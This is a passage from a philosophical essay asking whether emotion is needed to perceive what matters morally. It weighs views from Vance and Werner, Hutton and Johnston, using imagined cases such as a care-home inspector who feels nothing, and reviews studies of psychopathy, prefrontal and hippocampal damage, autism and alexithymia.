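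It is harder to believe that Mary could understand *why* pain is bad. If someone asked her, she could say that people hate it, but she couldn't explain why they do. Someone who has burned her hand can answer that it feels like *this*. The case that Mary lacks this understanding rests on thinking about examples like hers, and no experiment has tested it. Such understanding also seems to require only having felt something unpleasant. A woman who has had nothing worse than a migraine probably has a fair idea of what is bad about a kidney stone, though she may underestimate how bad it is.

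This supports the claim that people need feelings to acquire some moral understanding, but it doesn't show that they need to feel anything when they use it. A surgeon who had a kidney stone ten years ago can understand what is bad about her patient's pain while feeling comfortable herself.

Atiq, in *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue*, would say that even the surgeon is missing something. He provisionally accepts Bertrand Russell's idea that people can know a thing by being directly aware of it, which is different from knowing truths about it, and asks what would follow for ethics. Nobody can know another person's suffering in this way, but Atiq thinks that being distressed by it comes close, because the distress is itself unpleasant. He also argues that anyone who was directly aware of another person's suffering would necessarily want to relieve it, so indifference to suffering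 is a kind of ignorance.

If that is right, feeling something now would be part of the best knowledge anyone could have of someone else's pain. But the surgeon already wants to relieve her patient's pain, and it isn't clear what she would do differently if she knew it better. Distress also doesn't always make people help. Some visitors to a hospital ward are so upset by what they see that they go home. Atiq recognises this, and says it takes a kind of intellectual courage to attend to the other person's suffering instead of getting rid of one's own distress.

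Kahane's Mary was supposed to learn two things from her burn: why pain is bad and why she shouldn't inflict it on others. The burn seems much better suited to teaching her the first, because it shows her what is bad about pain for the person who has it. An interrogator may know this perfectly well from his own toothaches, and may even use that knowledge to decide how to hurt his prisoner.

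## Could someone notice everything relevant and feel nothing?

Ruth inspects care homes. In one of them she sees a bruise on a resident's wrist, a glass of water just out of his reach, and a nurse who talks over him to a colleague. She notices everything that matters but feels nothing. If someone like Ruth is possible, and she perceives what is morally salient as well as anyone else does, then affect isn't part of moral perception.

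Vance and Werner give the best reasons for thinking that noticing might be enough. They start from an idea they find in McDowell and others, that virtuous people are perceptually attuned to the features that make acts right or wrong. They ask what this attunement consists in, and compare it to a birdwatcher's expertise.

Perhaps a virtuous person sees wrongness or cruelty along with shapes and colours. Vance and Werner call this contentful moral perception, and they think someone can believe in moral sensitivity without accepting this view. They prefer what they call attentional moral perception, the view that people's attention tends to go to morally relevant properties and that changing what people attend to can change their moral judgements. On this view, Ruth's attention has to go to the glass, but she doesn't have to see the neglect itself.

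Vance and Werner think attention explains three abilities of virtuous people. Virtuous people notice things that others overlook, as Joan noticed the woman's discomfort on the subway. They also make fewer mistakes about what they notice, so they can tell a frightened resident from a tired one. And they recognise that a situation calls for moral thought before they apply any theory to it. Hutton, a critic of the view, offers further support for the claim that attention improves accuracy. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people describe a target on a screen more accurately when an arrow has drawn their attention to the right spot.

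None of this requires feeling. Ruth's concern for the residents or her training might direct her attention, and on the attentional account it doesn't matter which.

### The evidence about attention

Ana Gantman and Jay Van Bavel (2014) showed people words for 40 to 50 milliseconds, about the shortest time in which anyone can consciously see a word. Some were moral words, such as "justice", "victim" and "evil", and others were non-moral words of similar length and frequency. Vance and Werner report that participants identified the moral words faster and more often. The moral words were also more emotionally arousing, but their arousal didn't fully explain the difference.

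Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl suggested another explanation. "Justice" and "victim" are related in meaning, so reading one may make it easier to recognise the other, whereas the non-moral words had little to do with each other. They found a similar effect with words for clothes, to which human vision is presumably not specially attuned.

Hutton cites two broader criticisms that Firestone and Scholl make of research on moral perception. They say the experiments don't distinguish a change in what people perceive from a change in what they attend to, or seeing something that is morally significant from seeing it *as* morally significant. These are serious problems for contentful moral perception, but not for Vance and Werner, who claim only that people attend to things that matter. The pajamas result is a bigger problem for them. Even if the original result is sound, someone might read the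 word "victim" very quickly and still be slow to notice when a person needs help.

Vance and Werner also offer evidence closer to ordinary life. In one experiment, people saw faces with captions such as "threw a chair at his classmate". The researchers then showed a different picture to each eye, which makes people see the two pictures alternately. Faces that had appeared with descriptions of bad behaviour stayed in view longer. In another study, people looked at pictures of everyday dilemmas, such as whether to return a lost wallet. Those who looked at the faces more often gave better justifications for their decisions, whether or not they were autistic.

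Attention can also help people do wrong. Researchers asked participants which side of a screen had more dots, but sometimes paid them for choosing a particular side, whatever the right answer was. When participants had this incentive to cheat, they looked less at the part of the display that would have shown them the right answer.

These studies mostly show a correlation between attention and behaviour, but one experiment shows that attention can affect behaviour, at least when people are in a hurry. Participants accepted or rejected ways of dividing money between themselves and a stranger. When they had only a second and a half to decide, how generous they were depended on whose payment they looked at first, even when the experimenters chose at random which payment they had to look at first. When participants had ten seconds, what they looked at first made no difference.

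*Seeing Wrongness* (2024) argues that most of this evidence reflects cognitive rather than perceptual processes. That may be right, but it matters little here, because moral perception in the wide sense needn't take place in the visual system. A bigger problem comes from Vance and Werner's own explanation of another set of results. Before deciding whom to sacrifice in a dilemma, people looked more at the person they went on to choose, and afterwards they looked at that person less. Vance and Werner suggest that people may look at the victim out of empathic concern, and look away later because they feel guilty about a choice they still endorse.

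If so, some of the attention they describe depends on feeling. They could accept this, since their account leaves open what has to direct attention. But then we can't learn from these studies whether Ruth would notice what other people notice, because most participants presumably had ordinary feelings and no one asked them to set those feelings aside.

### Can people literally see that something is wrong?

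Defenders of contentful moral perception think that wrongness can be part of how an act looks. To show how this might work, Hutton (2024), in *Emotion-enriched moral perception*, describes a recorded sentence that researchers turned into whistles. The recording sounds like meaningless noise at first, but after people hear the original sentence, they hear words in the whistles. The recording now sounds different to them, so the change isn't only in what they believe about it. Philosophers call this cognitive penetration, where a person's background mental states change what she perceives. An act might come to look wrong in the same way.

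Vance and Werner mention some reasons for doubt. Wrongness doesn't seem to have a distinctive look. A glass just out of reach looks the same whether a nurse left it there through neglect or the resident pushed it away. Many philosophers also think moral properties don't cause anything, in which case they can't cause anyone to see them.

Even if such perceptions exist, it isn't clear that they need emotion. Hutton discusses George Orwell's essay "A Hanging" (1931), in which a condemned man steps aside to avoid a puddle. Orwell writes that he then saw "the unspeakable wrongness" of cutting short a healthy life. He says he had never realised this before, so an existing belief that hanging is wrong can't have made it look wrong to him. Hutton suggests that a stab of guilt may have made it look wrong.

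He thinks this would also explain how such perceptions could justify a belief. He imagines Julia, who believes through bad reasoning that homosexuality is wrong, and who therefore sees a kiss between two men as wrong. Her experience gives her no new reason for her belief, because the belief produced the experience. An emotion can be a fitting response to non-moral facts even in someone who has no justified moral beliefs yet, so a perception that comes from emotion needn't have this problem. But a perception that comes from an unfitting emotion doesn't justify a belief either. Katherine, another of his characters, has no principle against homosexuality but is outraged by the kiss, and he thinks her seeing it as wrong doesn't justify her in believing that it is.

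On this account, the guilt causes Orwell's perception but isn't part of it. Ruth would lack the perception only if emotion were its sole possible source, and Hutton notes that Werner has proposed another, a kind of learning within perception itself. Hutton also admits a simpler explanation. Perhaps Orwell felt guilty and concluded on that basis that hanging was wrong, while the scene looked just as it had before.

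Robert Audi's account allows emotion a larger role without requiring it. He thinks people perceive an injustice by perceiving the facts that make it unjust, much as they see that a man is angry by seeing his face. They don't have to infer the injustice. They sense that the act doesn't fit the situation, rather than seeing a distinct look, as they do with redness. Indignation may be so closely integrated with this sense that they can't separate the two.

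Could Ruth have this sense of unfittingness without finding it unpleasant? A piano tuner can hear that a note is flat without minding. If Ruth can sense moral unfittingness in the same way, then she lacks only something that often accompanies moral perception. In *Making Sense of Moral Perception*, McGregor sees problems with Audi's perceptual model and defends the eighteenth-century philosopher Francis Hutcheson's theory that people have a special moral sense.

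### Tolstoy at the guillotine

Hutton agrees with Vance and Werner that virtuous people attend to what matters, but he argues that attention can't explain how anyone knows right from wrong. People can't always see the relevant facts, even when they pay attention. A remark may be racist because of a coded phrase, and someone who doesn't know the phrase's history may hear nothing wrong however carefully she listens. But the main problem is that, apart from a few trivial cases, no moral conclusion follows from non-moral facts alone. Ruth may know all about the bruise, the glass and the nurse, but she still needs a way to conclude from these facts that the resident is being wronged.

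This seems right, but an emotional response also depends on getting from the facts to their moral importance. Ruth's colleague may be angry about the glass, but he is responding to where it is and why it is there. Hutton thinks a good upbringing trains people to respond to such facts with fitting emotions. If it can, it isn't obvious why it couldn't also train them to judge accurately without emotion. So the argument shows that attention isn't enough for moral knowledge, but not that the missing element has to be a feeling.

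Hutton's other argument is about experiences that change people's moral beliefs. As a young man, Leo Tolstoy believed in progress and thought it sometimes justified capital punishment. Then he watched an execution in Paris. In *A Confession*, he describes seeing the head leave the body and hearing it thump into the box. He writes that he understood, "not just with my intellect but with my whole being", that no theory of progress could justify this.

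Attention explains why Tolstoy remembered the thump, but Hutton argues that it can't explain why Tolstoy changed his mind. Tolstoy already knew that guillotines cut people's heads off, and if a friend had mentioned this during an argument about progress, it would have been a poor objection. If the execution only made him attend to such facts, he should have gone on believing that progress could justify it. Hutton concludes that Tolstoy must have been in some state that presented the execution *as* wrong, and horror is the obvious candidate.

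Vance and Werner could reply that attention makes facts vivid, and that Tolstoy hadn't fully taken in what an execution was. He may have known it only in the way that people who have never been in pain know that burns hurt. But his theory already allowed for the fact that executions are terrible for the people being executed. To change his mind, he had to give that fact more weight, which is itself a moral change. Vividness might explain this change, but we would still need to know why a vivid fact should seem weightier as well as clearer, and horror would explain that.

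Tolstoy may instead have had conflicting moral beliefs all along. The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon suggests this about Fred, an imaginary utilitarian who thinks slavery would be justified in a few rare cases, but gives up utilitarianism after watching *Roots*, a television series about slavery. In *Moral Experience*, Hutton objects that it is uncharitable to suppose everyone who changes their mind was inconsistent before. But many people are inconsistent, and Tolstoy probably believed it was wrong to kill a helpless man in most other circumstances. The suggestion is less convincing about Fred, because he had already thought carefully about slavery and reached a view.

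Horror can also mislead. Someone who watches a surgeon amputate a gangrenous leg may be as horrified as Tolstoy was, although the surgeon is doing the right thing. Hutton can say that emotions justify beliefs only when people have no good reason to distrust those emotions, and that the gangrene is a reason to distrust this one. But Tolstoy thought he had such a reason too, because he believed that executions helped society progress. He let his horror overrule that belief, but the person watching the surgeon shouldn't let horror overrule the case for amputating. If Tolstoy was right about executions, his horror was fitting and the other person's isn't, but he couldn't have learned that from the horror alone.

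### Would an unemotional intuition do as well?

Hutton varies the story about Fred to show that emotion is what changes people's minds. Barney has the same moral beliefs as Fred and understands everything in *Roots*, but he can't share other people's emotions and feels nothing. Hutton sees no reason to think that Barney would give up utilitarianism. Wilma reads the novel instead of watching the series. She doesn't see or hear any of the events, but they move her as much as they moved Fred, and she changes her mind too. So the change seems to depend on emotion rather than on seeing anything.

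A critic might say that Fred and Wilma have an intuition that slavery is always wrong, and that the emotion only accompanies it. Hutton replies that we already know people have emotions, so we shouldn't posit a further, mysterious state unless we need it. The critic would also have to explain why Barney lacks the intuition. The critic could say that emotion causes the intuition, but Hutton thinks the intuition would then add nothing to the explanation.

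But unemotional intuitions needn't be mysterious. Most English speakers can tell at once that "a red big bus" sounds wrong, though few can state the rule and hardly any are upset by the mistake. A linguist may even have to abandon a rule she has defended for years because it allows a sentence that sounds wrong to her. So the fact that Fred's new belief conflicts with his principles doesn't by itself show that the belief came from emotion.

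Hutton could make a better argument. Tolstoy seems to have needed to be at the execution, whereas a linguist can usually judge a sentence just as well at her desk. He already knew the relevant facts, so if his intuition was an unemotional response to them, he should have had it earlier, when he was thinking about guillotines at home. Emotion explains why he didn't, because people are usually more horrified by what they see than by what they know in the abstract. Novels can have a similar effect, as Wilma's did. This is good evidence that emotion *causes* people to change their moral beliefs, but not yet that it is part of recognising that they were wrong.

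It also has little bearing on people who don't change their minds. Hutton imagines Mr. Jaded, a teacher who can always tell when a pupil is being rude, though he can't say what rude acts have in common. He sends the pupils to the headteacher, but after years in the classroom he no longer feels anything about their rudeness. If he perceives the rudeness, then moral perception doesn't always consist of emotion.

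Hutton suggests that Mr. Jaded may have emotions he can't detect. People who are shown a frightening picture for about 25 milliseconds may have a faster heartbeat but report no feelings. In other experiments, emotional reactions that people weren't aware of affected how much they thought a drink was worth. But the constitutive claim is about states that feel good or bad. If Mr. Jaded's reaction doesn't feel like anything, it isn't affect, even if it makes him sweat. Perhaps it does feel faintly unpleasant and he doesn't notice, as people may not notice a fridge humming until it stops. That would be hard to test, since measuring his sweat would show that he was reacting but not that he felt anything.

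Hutton proposes instead that Mr. Jaded infers that the pupils are rude. He may be relying on principles he can't put into words, or comparing each pupil with others he has dealt with. In that case he isn't a counterexample, because he isn't having what Hutton calls a moral experience. Tired teachers may well make such inferences, but so may Joan, who has surely seen people struggle with shopping before, and anyone else who recognises a familiar kind of wrong. Explaining more of these cases as inference leaves Hutton fewer to explain by emotion.

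Hutton can say that Mr. Jaded learned what rudeness is when it still made him angry, which supports the acquisition claim. Similarly, if Ruth had feelings in the past, she can recognise neglect by comparing it with other cases, and her reports may be excellent. But suppose that every home she has visited ties confused residents to their chairs for their own safety, and that her principles allow it. Another inspector might watch a woman pull at the straps and realise that this is wrong. Hutton's account suggests that Ruth would notice the pulling and write it down without realising that tying the woman to her chair is wrong.

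### Does emotion direct attention?

Hutton ends by using the direction claim to explain the attention that Vance and Werner describe. He thinks virtuous people's fitting emotions draw their attention to what matters. This is plausible, but something has to set off the emotion. Hutton says in a note that people presumably monitor their surroundings for important things before they attend to them. If so, people start picking out what matters before the emotion begins. The experiment with moral words also counts slightly against him, if its result is genuine, because the words' emotional effects didn't fully explain why people noticed them.

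*Seeing Wrongness* agrees with Hutton that the attentional account needs to explain what drives attention. A checklist could drive Ruth's. If it includes checking whether residents can reach their water, she will look at the glass even if she doesn't care about anyone's thirst. An inspector who cares would probably catch more of what the list leaves out, but that is only the contingent role Little gives caring.

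### Johnston on what affect discloses

Johnston (2001), in *The Authority of Affect*, makes a stronger claim about what people like Ruth would miss. He begins by observing that even sincere praise in a letter of recommendation can be hollow if it only repeats the sort of thing admirers generally say. Ruth could write such praise. If visitors told her that a care home's garden is charming, she could say so in her report. But Johnston argues that without the appropriate affect, people are blind to determinate values, which here means the particular way this garden is charming.

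Johnston also argues that affect has a kind of authority over what we do. If a song delights a woman, her delight makes her likely to go on listening, and it also makes it intelligible that she should want to. An urge to touch wet paint may be just as strong, but it doesn't make the paint seem worth touching. Johnston thinks we can explain this authority only if affect discloses values that are really there. If the woman's delight were merely an effect of the song, it would be hard to see why it should make her desire appropriate.

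Two rival views deny that affect detects values in this way. Projectivists think that people project their own delight onto the song, and dispositionalists think that the song's value consists in its tendency to delight them. Wedgwood (2001), in *Sensing values?*, replies that Johnston hasn't shown that these views explain his starting assumptions any less well. This seems fair, since a dispositionalist can say, for example, that it makes sense to go on listening to a song that delights people like us, and that the delight has nothing further to detect. Wedgwood also suggests that affect might disclose values without being a way of literally sensing them.

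Johnston's argument is about what he calls sensuous values, such as being charming or disgusting, and he says he isn't dealing with the emotions. Hutton lists the article among works that support an emotional account of moral experience, but even if Johnston is right, it would take another argument to show that what holds for the charm of a garden also holds for the cruelty of a joke.

Mocking one man's accent and leaving another man's water out of reach can both be cruel, but in different ways. Someone might argue that Ruth could classify both as cruel without grasping what is particularly cruel about each. But to show that this matters, they would have to find some reason that she fails to recognise. If she can tell that the first man is owed an apology in front of his colleagues and the second needs someone to check on him every hour, it isn't clear what she has missed.

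Sensuous values sometimes matter morally too. The care home's day room is dreary, with brown curtains and a television that is always on, and the residents spend most of their lives there. This is bad for them, and on Johnston's view Ruth cannot see exactly how dreary the room is. She can still ask the residents what it is like, if she thinks to ask.

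## What do people with reduced emotion fail to see?

Ruth, the care home inspector who notices everything and feels nothing, is imaginary, but some real people are a little like her because of a brain injury or the way they developed. None of them lacks affect altogether, and most have other difficulties too. Still, the four claims about emotion lead us to expect different things of them.

If feelings only accompany moral perception, people who lose them should still see what matters about as well as before. If feelings direct attention, these people should overlook things, such as a man who can't reach his water, but do as well as anyone once a colleague points them out. If people need feelings to acquire moral perception, someone who loses them at fifty should still see what matters, but someone who never had them should not. If feelings are part of moral perception, the person who loses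 them at fifty should also fail to see what matters, even after being told about the water. They would know that the man can't reach his glass but wouldn't see this as a reason to move it.

It helps to compare people who lost their feelings early with people who lost them late. The man of fifty, like Ruth, can fall back on principles he already knows, so the claim that emotions help constitute moral perception predicts failures mainly in cases those principles don't cover. Defenders of the claim can fairly point this out, as long as they don't explain away every success this way.

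### Psychopathy and classroom rules

Philosophers often cite psychopaths as people who can't grasp morality because they lack emotion. Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, traces this picture to the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who wrote in 1941 that one of his patients seemed colour-blind to human values. The patient could repeat the right words but couldn't tell that he didn't understand them. Researchers now mostly use Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist. An interviewer scores someone from 0 to 2 on each of twenty items, such as callousness and lack of remorse, and usually counts a total of 30 or more as psychopathy.

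James Blair ran the best-known experiment in 1995, and *Caring and the Apprehension of Value* (Quigley 2015) describes it in detail. Blair told ten imprisoned psychopaths and ten other prisoners short stories about children. In four stories a child did something most people think morally wrong, such as hitting another child or smashing a piano, and in four others a child broke a convention, such as not talking in class. Blair asked whether each act was permissible, how serious it was and why, and whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Even three-year-olds usually say that a teacher can permit talking but not hitting.

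The psychopaths tended to say that a teacher couldn't permit either. They also mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the other prisoners did, and more often said the act was against the rules. Blair and colleagues later got similar results with twenty prisoners in each group.

*Psychopaths and blame* (Levy 2014) describes an explanation on which psychopaths don't empathise with victims, and so don't see suffering as a reason that holds whatever the teacher says. But this seems to predict the opposite of the mistake Blair's prisoners made. Someone who didn't see that a child's pain matters should think hitting no worse than talking once the teacher has allowed both, but the prisoners treated talking as though it were like hitting. Blair suggested that they wanted to show they had reformed. If so, their answers are weak evidence of what they could see, because a man who sees the difference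 clearly might exaggerate too.

The prisoners' reasons are more interesting, because people who didn't see a child's pain as the reason for the rule might well say only that hitting is against the rules. Quigley discusses Heidi Maibom's objection that plenty of people would say hurting others is wrong because God forbids it, and that it would be absurd to excuse them for hurting someone on the ground that they lack moral understanding. Maibom is right that one odd justification proves little. But a religious person could probably also explain why God forbids hitting, and it isn't clear whether Blair's prisoners could have explained why the rules forbid it.

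Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs*, changed the task so that exaggerating wouldn't help. They told 109 prisoners with varying psychopathy scores that exactly eight of sixteen acts broke only a convention, and asked them to work out which eight. Total scores on the psychopathy checklist didn't predict how well the prisoners did, although IQ and some components of psychopathy did. Quigley thinks this version was too easy, partly because words such as "explosives" gave answers away. A prisoner who knows that people object to explosives can sort the stories correctly without seeing for himself why the acts are wrong.

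### Small effects, and a doubt about empathy

Other researchers have given psychopaths different tests. Some used dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a train that will otherwise kill five people. Others asked people to rank reasons for and against an act, such as stealing a drug to save a dying wife. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 27 samples, with a total of 4,376 people. The correlation between psychopathy and atypical answers was 0.14 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22), so psychopathy accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation. The correlation was 0.16 for the dilemmas and 0.10 for the ranking of reasons, though the latter wasn't statistically significant. In the seven unpublished samples, the correlation was only 0.03.

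Even this small effect may not reflect a failure to see anything. Marshall and colleagues counted people as atypical if they were more willing to sacrifice one person for several, but a utilitarian would say these people gave the right answer.

Questionnaires about which considerations people find morally relevant offer a little more support for the idea that psychopaths miss something. In a separate analysis, Marshall and colleagues found that psychopathy went with less concern about harm (r = −0.26) and fairness (−0.17). But it also went with less concern about purity and authority, and the correlation for harm wasn't significantly stronger than the others. *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders* (Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl, 2011) studied 222 male offenders and linked psychopathy only to lower concern about harm and fairness. People who feel little for others may well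 see harm to others as less of a reason, but someone could also recognise a reason and report on a questionnaire that he gives it little weight.

Total psychopathy scores could hide larger effects. *Rational, emotional, or both* reports that the four components of psychopathy are related to people's choices in opposite ways, so these associations may cancel out when studies add the components together. But Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths (2020), in *Are Psychopathy Checklist (PCL) Psychopaths Dangerous, Untreatable, and Without Conscience*, reviewed the research and found no evidence that checklist scores predict a lack of conscience.

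Normal moral judgment in people with high psychopathy scores would count against the constitutive claim only if those people lack the moral emotions. Sackris describes a 1997 experiment in which Blair and colleagues measured how much men's skin conductance, a sign of bodily arousal, responded to pictures. Psychopathic men reacted less than other men to crying faces, but no differently to things like snakes and sharks.

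A later review by Larsen and colleagues, summarised in Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster*, casts doubt on the idea that such people generally lack empathy. The review covered 66 studies of empathy and emotion recognition, with 5,711 participants, and only 182 of 1,672 results (11 per cent) were statistically significant. The reviewers couldn't calculate a meaningful average effect because too many studies had left out the necessary figures. Counting significant results is a crude method, since a small study can easily miss a real difference. However, if empathy were reduced, studies with more statistical power should have found a reduction more often, and they found one less often.

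Brain scans don't settle whether psychopaths lack emotion, either. Sackris reports that Deming and Koenigs (2022) combined 25 imaging studies and found no sign of reduced activity in the amygdala. An earlier analysis, which shared sixteen of the same publications, was presented as confirming reduced activity there. If psychopaths feel about as much as other people do, we can learn very little from their moral judgements about what happens when feeling is missing.

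### Knowing what is wrong and not caring

Some psychopaths do terrible things, whatever their scores on these tests. Marshall and colleagues suggest the simplest explanation may be that these psychopaths understand morality but don't care about acting on it. Quigley thinks psychopaths know which acts are wrong but don't fully understand why. He thinks they have trouble seeing that other people matter, so they struggle to grasp how a serious threat to someone's welfare can override a rule.

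These two views predict different mistakes. Suppose a school forbids running in the corridor, and a girl runs to fetch a teacher because her friend is choking. Someone who understands morality but doesn't care about it will say she was right to run, while someone who has learned the rules without seeing what they are for might say she broke one. Defenders of the constitutive claim need to find failures like the second, but Blair's stories didn't include a case like this.

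There is some evidence that psychopaths not only care less about society's moral standards but also know less about what they are. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked some participants whether they personally found various acts acceptable and others whether society would. If people with psychopathic traits knew society's standards and only had lower standards of their own, their traits should have affected only the first group's answers. The results suggested that they differ from other people both in their own standards and in their knowledge of society's.

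*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply by reasoning in words. In three studies of people from the general community, psychopathic traits were correlated with judgements about frightening others, but only weakly with judgements about injuring them. Everyone knows that a broken arm is a harm, but it is easier to miss how bad it is to make a neighbour afraid to leave her flat. Perhaps people usually learn this by responding to other people's fear. This link between a specific emotional weakness and a specific gap in judgement is more informative than an overall score. But it is a correlation, and a reactive theorist can say that people feel less about others' fear because they don't recognise how bad it is for them.

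Reduced emotion may not explain why psychopaths fail to see what matters morally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014), Joshua May follows Maibom in thinking that rational deficits explain psychopaths' moral judgements better than emotional deficits do. If a psychopath also ignores good reasons to look after his own health and savings, his indifference to other people's suffering might be part of a general difficulty in responding to reasons.

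### Prefrontal damage in adults

People who suffer a brain injury in middle age are better evidence in one respect, because their relatives can describe what they were like before. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low behind the forehead, helps to produce emotional responses. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues tested six adults with damage to this area on both sides of the brain. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143. A clinician who didn't know the researchers' hypotheses rated five of them as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt. The researchers compared them with twelve healthy people and twelve who had brain damage elsewhere.

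Everyone read fifty short stories, each ending in a question about whether they would do something. The patients answered normally in the eighteen stories with no moral content and in eleven "impersonal" moral stories, such as one about turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The other 21 stories were "personal", meaning that the act would harm someone directly. In eight of these, almost everyone in the comparison groups gave the same answer, and every patient refused to do the act. One of the eight was about abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it.

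The groups differed only on the remaining thirteen stories, in which a character can do direct harm for a greater benefit, such as smothering her own baby to save a group of people. The patients' odds of agreeing to the harmful act were 4.7 times those of the healthy participants and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged participants.

Volunteers had rated the eight easy stories as no less emotional than the thirteen hard ones. So if people needed to feel horror to see that abandoning the baby was wrong, the patients should have had trouble with that story too. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on rules they still knew, such as not harming people and saving as many as possible. Both rules count against abandoning the baby, but they conflict about smothering it, and the patients' answers were unusual only where the rules conflicted.

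This result fits the constitutive claim, but it doesn't show that the patients failed to see what matters. McDowell thinks people have to see what matters when rules run out, and the patients' answers began to differ from everyone else's at about that point. But a patient who agrees to smother the baby may see exactly how bad it is and think several deaths would be worse. The researchers also asked what people *would* do, so some of the healthy participants may have refused because they couldn't bear to do it, rather than because they thought it wrong.

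The patients still had some feelings. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. *The role of social cognition in decision making* notes that patients with this kind of damage reject unfair offers more often than other people do, apparently because they get angry. They seem to have lost much of their concern for others but still resent being treated unfairly themselves.

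People with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory, show the reverse pattern. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports that these patients were less willing than other people to harm one person to save several, and that their skin conductance showed more emotional arousal. Together with the findings on prefrontal patients, this makes it likely that emotion affects which answer people give. It leaves open whether emotion helps them see what matters or only makes some acts harder to contemplate.

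Another finding looks more like a failure to see something. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that patients with prefrontal damage tend to judge acts by their results and neglect what the person intended. For example, a woman stirs white powder into a friend's coffee, believing it is poison, but it is sugar. A patient may think she did little wrong because nobody was hurt. If the story states what she believed, he knows it, but it doesn't seem to strike him as important. If emotions help constitute moral perception, people without the right feelings should fail in this way. However, the same review suggests that these patients have trouble taking account of anything that isn't in front of them, including future events, so their neglect of intentions may have more to do with imagination than with feeling.

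### Damage in childhood

People who suffer similar injuries in childhood seem to do much worse than those injured as adults. According to *The neurobiology of moral sense*, damage to this part of the brain before the age of sixteen can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that persists despite repeated attempts to correct it. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had been injured before they were sixteen months old. Both were reasonably intelligent and had good homes, but they lied and stole and showed little remorse. When given moral dilemmas, they thought mostly about avoiding punishment, whereas people injured as adults usually still know the ordinary moral rules.

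In 2014, Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues compared patients injured while growing up with patients injured as adults. Those injured while growing up were more likely than other people to approve of breaking moral rules or hurting someone for their own benefit, while those injured as adults rejected such acts, as healthy people do.

The acquisition claim predicts this pattern without further assumptions, and I know of no better evidence for it. The constitutive claim can explain the pattern too, but only with the added assumption that the adults remembered rules they had learned while they still had their feelings, and rejected these acts by applying them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because such patients are rare and the damage does more than reduce feeling. A child who doesn't learn from punishment, or who can't foresee what will happen next week, might grow up selfish for those reasons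 instead.

Some people with reduced emotion may learn what matters morally later, and by means other than feeling. *Do Juvenile Offenders Have Different Morals*, from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that young offenders show a wider range of unusual moral views than adults with psychopathic traits do. The article suggests that the adults' moral reasoning may have matured, or that they may have become better at giving respectable answers. If their reasoning has matured, they may have learned some of what other people learn through feeling.

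### Autism and alexithymia

In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), Jeanette Kennett compared psychopaths with autistic people to argue that moral agency doesn't depend on empathy. She assumed that both groups find it hard to empathise. Yet many autistic people try hard to do what is right, and they are dismayed to learn that they have hurt someone, while psychopaths typically aren't. So a lack of empathy can't be what is wrong with psychopaths.

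Kennett thinks the important thing is caring about finding out what reasons there are and acting on them, an idea she relates to Kant's moral philosophy. An autistic man might not realise that he has embarrassed a colleague by correcting her in a meeting. If she tells him, he can take her embarrassment as a reason to talk to her privately next time, without feeling embarrassed himself.

If Kennett is right, people who don't readily empathise can still recognise someone's distress as a reason. But the man had to be told, so his case is compatible with the claim that feelings direct attention. It is also compatible with the constitutive claim if his concern for reasons is something he feels. Victoria McGeer objected to Kennett along these lines. She suggested that many autistic people have a strong desire for order, and that their moral seriousness comes from this desire rather than from reason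 alone. On her account, affect is still involved, though it isn't sympathy.

Frédérique de Vignemont and Uta Frith questioned whether autistic people lack empathy in the relevant sense. Someone may be slow to work out that a friend is upset and then be very distressed when they find out. They also pointed out that following rules strictly isn't the same as concern for other people. That objection applies to some of Kennett's evidence, but not to the man in the meeting, who changed what he did because of how his colleague felt.

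More recent research separates autism from alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions. About half of autistic people have alexithymia, compared with about one in twenty other people. In 2010 Geoffrey Bird and colleagues scanned people's brains while someone close to them received painful stimulation. The more alexithymic the people scanned were, the less their insula responded, and autism made no further difference. Alexithymia may therefore explain why earlier studies found less empathy in autistic people.

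Moral judgement shows a similar split. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* found that people with more alexithymic traits made more utilitarian judgements because they felt less concern for others. In 2016 Indrajeet Patil and colleagues found that autistic adults answered emotional moral dilemmas much as other people did. Their analysis suggested that two opposing tendencies had cancelled out. Alexithymic traits went with less concern for the victim and more willingness to sacrifice one person for several, while autistic traits went with more personal distress and less willingness to make that sacrifice.

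Rebecca Brewer and colleagues found in 2015 that alexithymia predicted how acceptable people found emotionally provocative statements, but only among people who weren't autistic. The autistic participants didn't seem to base their judgements on emotion, and autism by itself didn't predict how people judged the statements. This supports Kennett's suggestion that people can reach ordinary moral judgements by different routes. However, her argument is about moral agency, and the participants were judging statements that someone else had written.

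Alexithymia is also an awkward test of the constitutive claim, because a woman who can't tell whether she is sad, angry or hungry still feels bad. If she feels a pang she can't name when a child falls over, the pang could be part of her seeing that the child needs help. Only people with alexithymia who also feel less are anything like Ruth.

### What written stories leave out

Nearly all of these researchers gave people the relevant facts in words. A participant reads that a train will kill five people, that a man is standing on the bridge, and that his body would stop the train. She doesn't have to notice the man, because the researcher has already decided which facts matter and left out details such as the colour of the man's coat. She also knows that the researcher wants her moral opinion, because he asks for it at the end of the story.

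So these tests can't detect the first failure John might make on the subway, not noticing that the woman is uncomfortable. They can only partly detect the second, not seeing her discomfort as relevant, because mentioning it in the story already suggests that it is. There is already reason to worry about this, since the people who can't feel pain did better with descriptions of injuries than with films of victims who showed no reaction.

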